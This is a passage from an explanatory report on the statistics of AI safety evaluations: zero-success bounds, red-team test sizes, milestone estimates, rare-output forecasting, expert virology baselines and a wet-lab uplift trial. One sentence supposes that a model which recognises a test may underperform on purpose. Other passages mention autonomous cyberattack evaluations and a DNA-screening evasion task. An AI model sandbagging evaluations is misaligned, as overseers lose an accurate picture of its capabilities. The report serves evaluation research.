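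An upper bound for zero successes usually puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, because a rate can't be negative. The interval of 7% to 65% put 2.5% on each side. Under that convention, the upper bound for 0 of 10 would be 31%, so evaluators should state which convention they used.

The upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one, though nothing in the data suggests that the new agent is worse. The paper instead starts from a prior (what one believed before seeing the data) centred on the old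 agent's risk. After the 167 patients, the average estimate is 0.022% and the upper bound is 0.11%.

This works well when there is an old agent to learn from. Without one, the choice of prior can determine the answer. Winkler and colleagues show that after 0 of 10, priors that statisticians regard as neutral give upper bounds from nearly zero to 24%. For an AI model, the best prior evidence is probably its predecessor's record and how far the failed runs got. Unlike in the medical example, this evidence often makes it reasonable to expect a higher rate than the zero alone would suggest.

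### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how strong the evidence is from a test with no harmful results. The paper is about tests that count harmful responses to a set of prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to counts of successful attacks.

The calculation compares elevated risk, where 1 response in 1,000 is harmful, with acceptable risk, where the rate is half that. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a widely used collection. The chance of seeing no harmful responses is 0.999^520, or 59%, under elevated risk and 0.9995^520, or 77%, under acceptable risk. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the hypotheses equally likely should therefore lower their probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44% after 520 harmless responses.

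Suppose instead that exactly one response is harmful. This has a 31% chance under elevated risk and a 20% chance under acceptable risk, so the likelihood ratio is 1.54, and the same person should raise their probability of elevated risk from 50% to 61%. On Kaur's logarithmic scale, one harmful response provides 1.7 times as much evidence as zero harmful responses.

How large would a test have to be for a clean sheet to count for more? Let p be the elevated rate and r the ratio of the acceptable rate to the elevated one. To multiply the odds of elevated risk by a factor τ, a clean sheet needs about

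n = −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

With r at one half, the exact calculation gives these numbers of prompts:

| What a clean sheet should achieve | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the required factor from the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs the factor in the bottom row. At 1%, several existing test sets are large enough or nearly so. At 0.01%, none of the eight that Kaur examined comes close, since the largest has 2,100 prompts.

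If the size of the test is limited, the formula gives a minimum elevated rate, below which zero successes are only weak evidence. With at most 100,000 prompts, zero successes can't even halve the odds that the model has the elevated rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that may be rarer than this, Kaur advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

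Evaluators of autonomous attacks reach the lowest success rate they can test for much sooner, because each run is expensive. Irregular reported a cost of $40 a run for its network challenge. At that price, cutting the odds of an elevated rate tenfold would cost about $18,000 if that rate is 1% (458 runs) and about $185,000 if it is 0.1% (4,602 runs). Ten runs without a success halve the odds only if the elevated rate is about 13% or more.

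#### The crossing point

Suppose an evaluation uses n prompts to distinguish a harmful-response rate of p from a lower rate of r × p. Zero harmful responses and a single harmful response are equally strong evidence when p is approximately ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r)), which is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts and r = 1/2. The single harmful response is stronger evidence if p is below that value, and weaker if p is above it.

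The second half of that result is less reassuring than it sounds. At an elevated rate of 1%, the two hypotheses predict about five and about three harmful responses. Seeing just one therefore favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, and seeing none favours it by about 14 to 1. Kaur is right that seeing none is the stronger evidence here, but both results point towards safety, so the comparison does not show a clean result overruling a discovered failure.

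The ratio of 1.54 also depends on the choice of hypotheses. Because they are only a factor of two apart, a single harmful response can never favour elevated risk by more than 2 to 1, however rare the harm. Evaluators often want to know whether a model can do something at all. A single success shows that it can, if the success is genuine and the evaluator can reproduce it, but no number of failures can quite rule the capability out. Kaur treats this as a separate question, for which the strength of a reproduced success as evidence depends only on the chance that it is a false positive.

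#### What counts as an independent trial

Kaur's formulas and the rule of three need independent trials, as pass@k does. Prompts in a test set are often not independent, because their writers produce many variants of a few templates. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so the tenth refusal adds little information.

Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three would then give a bound of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modeling the clustering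 itself for published intervals.

Agent runs have a similar problem. Ten fresh runs on The Last Ones are nearly independent evidence about that network, but they are closer to a single trial for corporate networks in general, because every run faced the same machines and the same flaws. The interval of 7% to 65% accounts for chance variation between runs but not for variation due to which network AISI built. AISI has pointed out that evaluation data are nested, with repetitions inside tasks and tasks inside domains, and that analyses that overlook this can over- or underestimate what models can do.

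A developer can also leave the unit of counting unclear. In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur notes that readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

Even a large independent sample gives a success rate only for the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 questions from real users, and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without some reason to think that test prompts resemble real attacks, zero successes in a test put no upper limit on the success rate in actual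 use.

### Estimating a rate from parts of the task

Some tasks are so hard that an evaluator might need thousands of runs to see one success. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such rates indirectly. Their first method splits a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the model at each milestone as though it had already passed the earlier ones, measures how often it passes that milestone, and multiplies the rates together. If a task has three milestones and the model passes each 20% of the time, the estimated overall success rate is 0.8%. At that rate, it would take 125 full runs on average to see one success, while 50 runs at a single milestone would produce about ten passes.

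The method can give very low upper bounds from very few runs. One of Phuong's tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at each milestone. For each model, the researchers put the chance of completing the task in a single try below 1 in 2,700. Ten failed runs of the whole task would have given an upper bound of 26%.

Multiplying four upper bounds of 26% would give about 1 in 220, which is far too pessimistic because the four true rates are unlikely to all be at their upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism in this way. Phuong and colleagues avoided this by calculating a single bound for the product.

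*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses those forty failures to estimate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt here is one try at one milestone. The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the limit is at least 169 attempts, or 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is only 10.

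The gap depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If the milestones are equally hard, the record is compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% on each. At that rate, an agent that must start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 16,600 from any given start. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes among its attempts, and the chance of that exceeds 1% with eleven attempts. Intruders often keep what they have gained, such as a stolen password or a foothold on one machine, so the smaller number, which assumes that progress is kept, is probably more relevant for cyberattacks.

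Both answers depend on two assumptions that the test doesn't check. Success rates measured from the evaluator's prepared starting points must be at least as high as those from any position the agent would reach by itself, and there must be no other route to the goal.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so that they could compare its estimates with real success rates. They made 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone. The method did well when they counted a full run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, with the measured rate falling outside the 97.5% interval for just one task. The measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks when they counted any run with the right final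 answer. The method's estimates were then consistently too low, because the models were finding routes that the milestones left out. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, so it would probably do worse on an open-ended attack.

Phuong's second method, for milestones that the model never passes, measures how much expert help the model needs. At each step the model proposes several actions, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks action number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i × (i + 1)). Picks of 1, 2 and 1 over three steps give an estimate of 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or 1 in 24.

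The flaw appears when the model needs no help, because the method halves the estimate at each step even if the model's first suggestion is always right. A task with ten easy steps gets an estimate of about 1 in 1,000, even if the model would complete it nearly always. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates showed little correlation with real success rates and were always too low, which is the wrong direction for error in a safety test.

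### Forecasting rare responses

Developers test chatbots on thousands of prompts and then release them to users who send billions. Simply repeating the same requests can reveal much that a short test misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the likeliest next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead chose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

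(They drew more than three million answers from each model, so Kaur's limit of 100,000 is a matter of budget. But 10,000 answers to one request still say little about other requests.)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the risk of a large deployment from a small test. The first step is to measure the probability that each test query will produce a harmful response. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can produce no harmful responses during the test, so these probabilities provide information that is missing from a count of zero.

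Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p, and plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed, even if the test contained only 1,000 queries.

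They tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some forecasts missed so badly that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest.

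So the forecasts give an order of magnitude at best. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as in the test, without adapting to the model's replies as real attackers do. The method also needs a probability for each query. For a single sentence, a developer can get this from the model's own calculations, but for a network attack lasting many hours, the only practical way is to run the attack repeatedly.

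In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two ways the straight-line forecast can fail. The scores may curve upwards beyond the range of the test, or real users may send a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test doesn't include. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about a hundred. They tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one case chosen to show a large error.

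Other methods directly estimate the rare probability for a given query. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 answers, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that an innocuous rewording of a request can change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

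Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an example of the rare output, because it then returns zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) proposes fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and calculating how often that distribution would produce the output. This can work without any examples, but it assumes that parts of the activity are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, points out that the method ensures only that these parts are uncorrelated. That is a weaker condition, so the estimate can be biased.

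### Three explanations for a zero

Zero successes can mean that the model cannot do the task, that the test stopped too early, or that the elicitation was weak. All three look the same in a table of results, but they need different follow-up tests.

A test can stop too early because the evaluator made too few runs or because each run was too short. With too few runs, the rule of three shows how high the true success rate could still be, but if each run was too short, more runs of the same length won't help. For example, no model has yet succeeded on The Last Ones within 10 million tokens. A thousand failures at that limit would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, but only for that token budget. The evaluator can check whether runs are too short by raising the limit on a few of them and seeing whether the model gets further.

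Weak elicitation is harder to spot, though the failed runs sometimes reveal it, as when a model keeps making errors with a badly designed tool. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the evaluator applies the same procedure to a model known to have the capability. If that model also scores zero, the test can't detect the capability. Kaur reports that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often the procedure succeeds on them.

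The control also shows how informative a zero is. Suppose testers succeed in 90% of campaigns against a capable model and, because of false alarms, appear to succeed in 10% of campaigns against an incapable one. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is capable by a factor of nine. If a fixed set of prompts were used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, the same cut in the odds would take about 4,400 harmless responses in a row. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the testers send, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose. If it does and the control behaves normally, the zero will look more informative than it is.

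If the positive control succeeds and the model still fails with larger budgets and better tools, the most likely explanation is that the model cannot do the task. Even then, the evidence covers only the methods people have tried.

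## Comparing a model's rate with human performance

Even a rate from thousands of independent runs is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same test. The nonprofit SecureBio has built several biology tests on which experts get most questions wrong, so a model can also answer most questions wrong and still outscore the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with human experts on four of these tests.

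| Test | Beam's score | Expert reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 2.7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 52.0% | 21.1% | 2.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 31% | 2.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | 1.5 |

Beam scores lowest on the test where its relative lead over experts is largest. Someone who saw only the scores would think that test was the model's weakest subject.

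### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 322 virology questions in OpenAI's system card make up the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. SecureBio, the nonprofit that built the test, describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research, and just under six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from problems in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image, such as a photograph of cells to interpret.

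A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. For its baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from the areas they had named as their specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared each virologist with the model on the questions that person had answered, and o3 outperformed 94% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on the test and outperformed 81% of the virologists.

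Specialists score low in their own field partly because SecureBio filtered for questions that call for experience and can't be looked up. The all-or-nothing scoring explains much of the rest. Suppose a question lists six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of full marks is then q^6. An expert score of 22.1% corresponds to a q of about 78%, and o3's 43.8% to about 87%. On these assumptions, o3's doubled score reflects a gain of about nine percentage points in accuracy on each statement.

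Each official answer is a view that a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how well a single person or model can identify that consensus. SecureBio suggests that models do this well because their training data contain the views of many specialists. It also found cases in which models consistently disagreed with the official answers. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the answer key, and SecureBio now questions how well expert knowledge can serve as a standard.

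Newer models have moved further ahead. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.0%, outperforming every virologist who had taken the test even though it got nearly half the questions wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next model. By November, open-weight models had reached similar scores. Reflection AI tested 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions in a revised, 279-question version of the test, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. Because the test was revised, these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

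#### What the percentile leaves out

"Beats 94% of virologists" is less exact than it sounds, because each virologist answered only some of the questions. Suppose every virologist had a 22% chance of answering any question correctly, and each answered ten. About one in twenty would get five or more right by luck, so a model averaging 43.8% would outscore only about 95% of them, even though it was better than all of them. The few virologists who outscored o3 may have been better than it at these questions, or just lucky.

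Luck has the opposite effect when the model is weak. In the same example, a model averaging 15% would beat about a third of the virologists, those who got at most one question right, even though it was less capable than all of them. A statement such as "outperforms 30% of experts" can therefore make a poor model look like a middling expert. Readers need to know how many people took part and how many questions each answered.

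### The choices that make a baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, has a checklist for reporting human baselines. A developer that compares a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It should describe the conditions of the human test, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the model's test. If it summarises the human scores with something other than the mean or the statistic it used for the model, it should explain why. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as expert judgement.

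Few benchmark papers elsewhere in AI report a human score together with the conditions that produced it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. These benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, and evaluators who do test them may be more careful.

**Who the people are** can greatly change the comparison. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave VCT questions to people from fields such as English and philosophy. With internet access but no language model, these novices averaged 5.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they averaged 10.4%, compared with 31% for experts. A model that scored 15% on the VCT would look weak compared with a virologist, but its score would be about three times the novices'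 average.

Which group to compare against depends on the decision. If the concern is that a model could help beginners, their score is the natural starting point, since a model can be useful to them well before it matches a specialist. An expert baseline is necessary for judging whether a model could advance a skilled team's work. The novice score comes from only ten people, and it was likely to be low partly because SecureBio had removed questions that similar people could answer.

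Time and tools also affect the expert score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Barring colleagues helps isolate one person's knowledge, but laboratory researchers usually consult each other. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls taking photographs and notebooks to several colleagues whenever an experiment failed during a PhD. A research group could probably beat 22%, so that figure shouldn't be taken as the limit of what human virologists can work out.

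**The number of attempts** should be the same for the model and the people it is compared with. SecureBio averages a model's score over at least ten runs of the VCT, which is a fairer comparison with people who answered each question once than the model's best run would be. Reflection AI reports both an average and a best-of-three score for a task in which a model tries to get DNA sequences past the screening that suppliers use. Beam averaged 27.9% over its attempts, but scored 51.6% when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted. If the second figure were compared with a single human attempt, the model would get credit for its extra attempts as well as its skill.

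Refusals cause a related mismatch. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and did very well on the few it answered. SecureBio marks such scores on its charts because they cover a different, and possibly easier, set of questions than the human baseline does.

How participants are paid can affect how hard they try. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the novices who worked on the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by secretly using a language model. It also gave them little reason, beyond conscientiousness, to keep working on a question that had already taken an hour. Someone determined to build a weapon would have a stronger motive, so a baseline from hourly workers may understate how well such a person would do.

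The last choice is **which human score to report**. In Reflection AI's comparison, the 14% for World-Class Biology is a level just above the experts' mean, while the 31% and 33% are levels just above the median. If a few experts do far better than the others, the mean will be higher than the median, and a model could beat the median but not the mean. OpenAI often uses a stricter standard, the expert at the 80th percentile.

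Comparing a model with the best individual is the strictest standard, and also the one most affected by luck. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on World-Class Biology except one, who had answered only two questions. Someone with a 14% chance on each question would get both right about 2% of the time, so a perfect score from one person in a large group would not be surprising. The top score also tends to rise as more people take the test, so a claim that a model is "better than the best human" means little without the size of the group.

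### Human time as a baseline

For long cyber tasks, evaluators rarely have a human success rate. They usually report how long a person would need instead, such as the 20 hours that AISI estimates for The Last Ones. This estimate is for a person who finishes the task, so it provides no human success rate to compare with Mythos Preview's 3 out of 10. That 30% would be an excellent result if only a fifth of professionals could take over the network within a week, but a poor one if nearly all of them could.

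Comparing the model's cost with the time an expert would need can still help readers interpret a low success rate. In the CyberGym tests, each flaw that Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced cost about $11, while a human expert would have needed an estimated five hours. Even if the expert actually needed only one hour, that hour would normally cost more than $11. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the flaws it reproduced were probably easier than average.

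An estimated time is a judgement, often by someone who already knows the solution and can easily underestimate how long others will spend on dead ends. A measured time comes from watching people do the task, which costs far more and requires deciding how to count those who fail. Suppose ten professionals try a task with a limit of ten hours. Four finish, after eight hours on average, and six run out of time. The average for those who finished is eight hours, but the group spent 92 hours in total to produce four successes, or 23 hours for each. The 23-hour figure is the human counterpart of expected cost per success. Both figures are correct, but the second is nearly three times the first, so a report that gives a measured time should also state how many people failed.

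Errors in human times also affect the time horizon, a popular summary measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a chosen success rate. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduces AISI's chart of cyber time horizons, which uses a success rate of 80%. At that rate, a model would normally have a horizon below 20 hours even if it completed a 20-hour attack in 30% of its runs.

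If every human completion time behind such a chart were twice too long, every time horizon would be too. The estimated pace of progress would stay the same, but the date at which models reached a given horizon would be off by one doubling time, which is 4.7 months on the trend AISI found before Mythos Preview. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it would distort the trend itself. Such an error is plausible, since few evaluators can pay people to work on a problem for days. The newest models' horizons are also uncertain because these models succeed at so many of AISI's tasks that their horizons lie near or beyond the length of the longest ones.

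AISI also sorts its shorter hacking tasks by the skill they demand, as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. Mythos Preview scored 73% on the expert tasks. The expert label describes the difficulty of the tasks, so the score doesn't show how the model compares with human experts. Experts might solve more than 73% of the tasks, or fewer, particularly outside their specialties.

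### What beating the experts leaves open

A model's 52% on the VCT reflects only its answers to questions, while a virologist who scores 22% can usually also handle a pipette, keep cells alive and notice when something is wrong. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT more informative than the other common biology benchmarks because it targets practical knowledge that rarely gets written down. But they note that such tests don't cover physical skill, which people learn by doing, or access to a well-equipped laboratory. They conclude that a poor score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous.

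The first half of that conclusion depends on the human baseline. A score of 20% on the VCT is close to the expert average, so it offers little reassurance even though it looks low. A score of 5% is about what novices manage with a search engine, which is much more reassuring if the elicitation was sound.

The laboratory trial with novices is evidence that the ambiguity is real. It found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, even though o3 was already outscoring most virologists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) suggests that one reason may be that experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms and the details that matter, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that 40% of the participants never uploaded an image. More than two-thirds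 of the questions on the full VCT include one, so these participants never used the models in the way that most of the test measures.

SecureBio had anticipated part of this objection. It accepts that asking a detailed question takes some expertise, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where an expert's advice is needed. The VCT covers the problems that arise at that point, but a question set can't show whether beginners get that far. Developers could once cite scores below the expert level as evidence against serious risk. METR argues that developers also need trials with people now that models have passed that level on most biology benchmarks.

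A model and a person can also get the same score but make different mistakes. Suppose a project involves ten problems, and a researcher and a model can each solve five. If the model solves the five that the researcher can't, together they can finish the project. If it solves the same five, it only speeds up the work. Zhang and colleagues found a hint that people and models can solve different problems on Humanity's Last Exam, where novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The evidence is weak, though, because a few participants had found the exam's questions posted online.

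Models can also retry a task more cheaply than people can, so comparing single attempts may understate how useful a model is, at least to a user who can tell which answer is right.

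## Uplift and the comparison of two low rates

Uplift trials measure how much people gain from using a model, which comparing the model's score with an expert's doesn't show. They compare the success rate of people who have the model with that of a control group that usually has only the internet, which Anthropic describes as the most easily accessible alternative. When both rates are low, a few participants' results can determine which is higher.

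In the first trials, in 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each had people plan parts of a biological attack, some with a model and some with only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Later studies moved into the laboratory but stayed small. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a peptide. Researchers have since used the method in cybersecurity. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), commissioned by AISI, examines how much models help people below expert level.

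### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far, with 153 novices. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

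Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and made them pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive through several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and get cells to produce a harmless virus. Two side tasks involved handling small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

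Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

These rates include retries, since participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. Those who succeeded at cell culture typically needed three attempts with models and four without. The 5.2% is a beginner's success rate over eight weeks of trying and learning from mistakes. Using it in the pass@k formula to predict how the same person would do with more attempts would count the retries twice.

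The 5.2% rate is also not the chance that a beginner with a model could make a dangerous virus. Active Site made success more likely by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying the cloning, letting participants do the tasks separately without joining them into one project, and choosing a virus that is generally easier to produce than influenza. The eight-week limit, however, made success less likely.

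### What the trial could have detected

Nine people finished the core tasks, four in the model group and five in the internet group. If models made no difference, chance would put four or more of the nine in the model group about 76% of the time, so the result shows no sign of a benefit. But with so few finishers, the study could hardly have detected one. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least eight of the nine had been in the model group. If the internet group had still had five finishers, the model group would have needed 13, a success rate of 17%.

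Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give 90% power to detect the difference. Both rates were far lower. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the researchers estimate that they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and 73% power to detect a tripling. Those increases correspond to true success rates of about 12% and 17% in the model group. So even if models had nearly doubled the chance of finishing, there was about a two in three chance that the trial would not have found a significant difference.

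A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A METR researcher was a senior author of the existing trial, which METR says cost $1.9 million, though METR considers a lack of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out an effect. The interval for the ratio is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The result is more informative in percentage points, where the difference was −1.4, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. This is good evidence against the 21.6-point gain that the trial's designers had planned for. A five-point gain remains possible, and would be a large proportional increase from a starting rate of 6.6%.

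#### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were out. The median forecast was that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and the differences between them are uncertain.

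The trial can test these forecasts much better than it can test for a modest uplift. If the true rate with models were 27%, four or fewer of 77 participants would finish in about one trial in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen in about one trial in 280. The result for the internet group is consistent with the median forecast of 12%, since at that rate five or fewer of 76 participants would finish in nearly one trial in ten. The forecasters clearly overestimated how well beginners would do with models, but may have been roughly right about how well they would do without them.

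After learning the results, respondents gave a median forecast of 7% for the model group if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. They also slightly lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. METR thinks the internet group's result will remain useful because the ability of unaided novices had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds a gain of 15 percentage points, researchers will have a measured baseline to compare it with.

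### Single tasks and partial progress

More people succeeded at the individual tasks than at the whole sequence, so those results are less sensitive to one or two participants.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 63 | 59 | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 |
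| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but 5.2% of its members completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Both rates are far higher than the 2.0% and 1.2% obtained by multiplying each group's success rates on the three tasks. People who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the others, partly because nobody could start virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. The main result therefore depended on a few capable people and which group they were assigned to.

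The strongest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the success rates were 69% with models and 55% without. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if models had no effect. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

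This is fair evidence that models helped, but the second comparison is weaker evidence than its P value suggests. Leaving out people who missed sessions can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The researchers also compared the groups on four tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If models had no effect and the tasks were independent, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one task would show a gap as unlikely as the one in cell culture.

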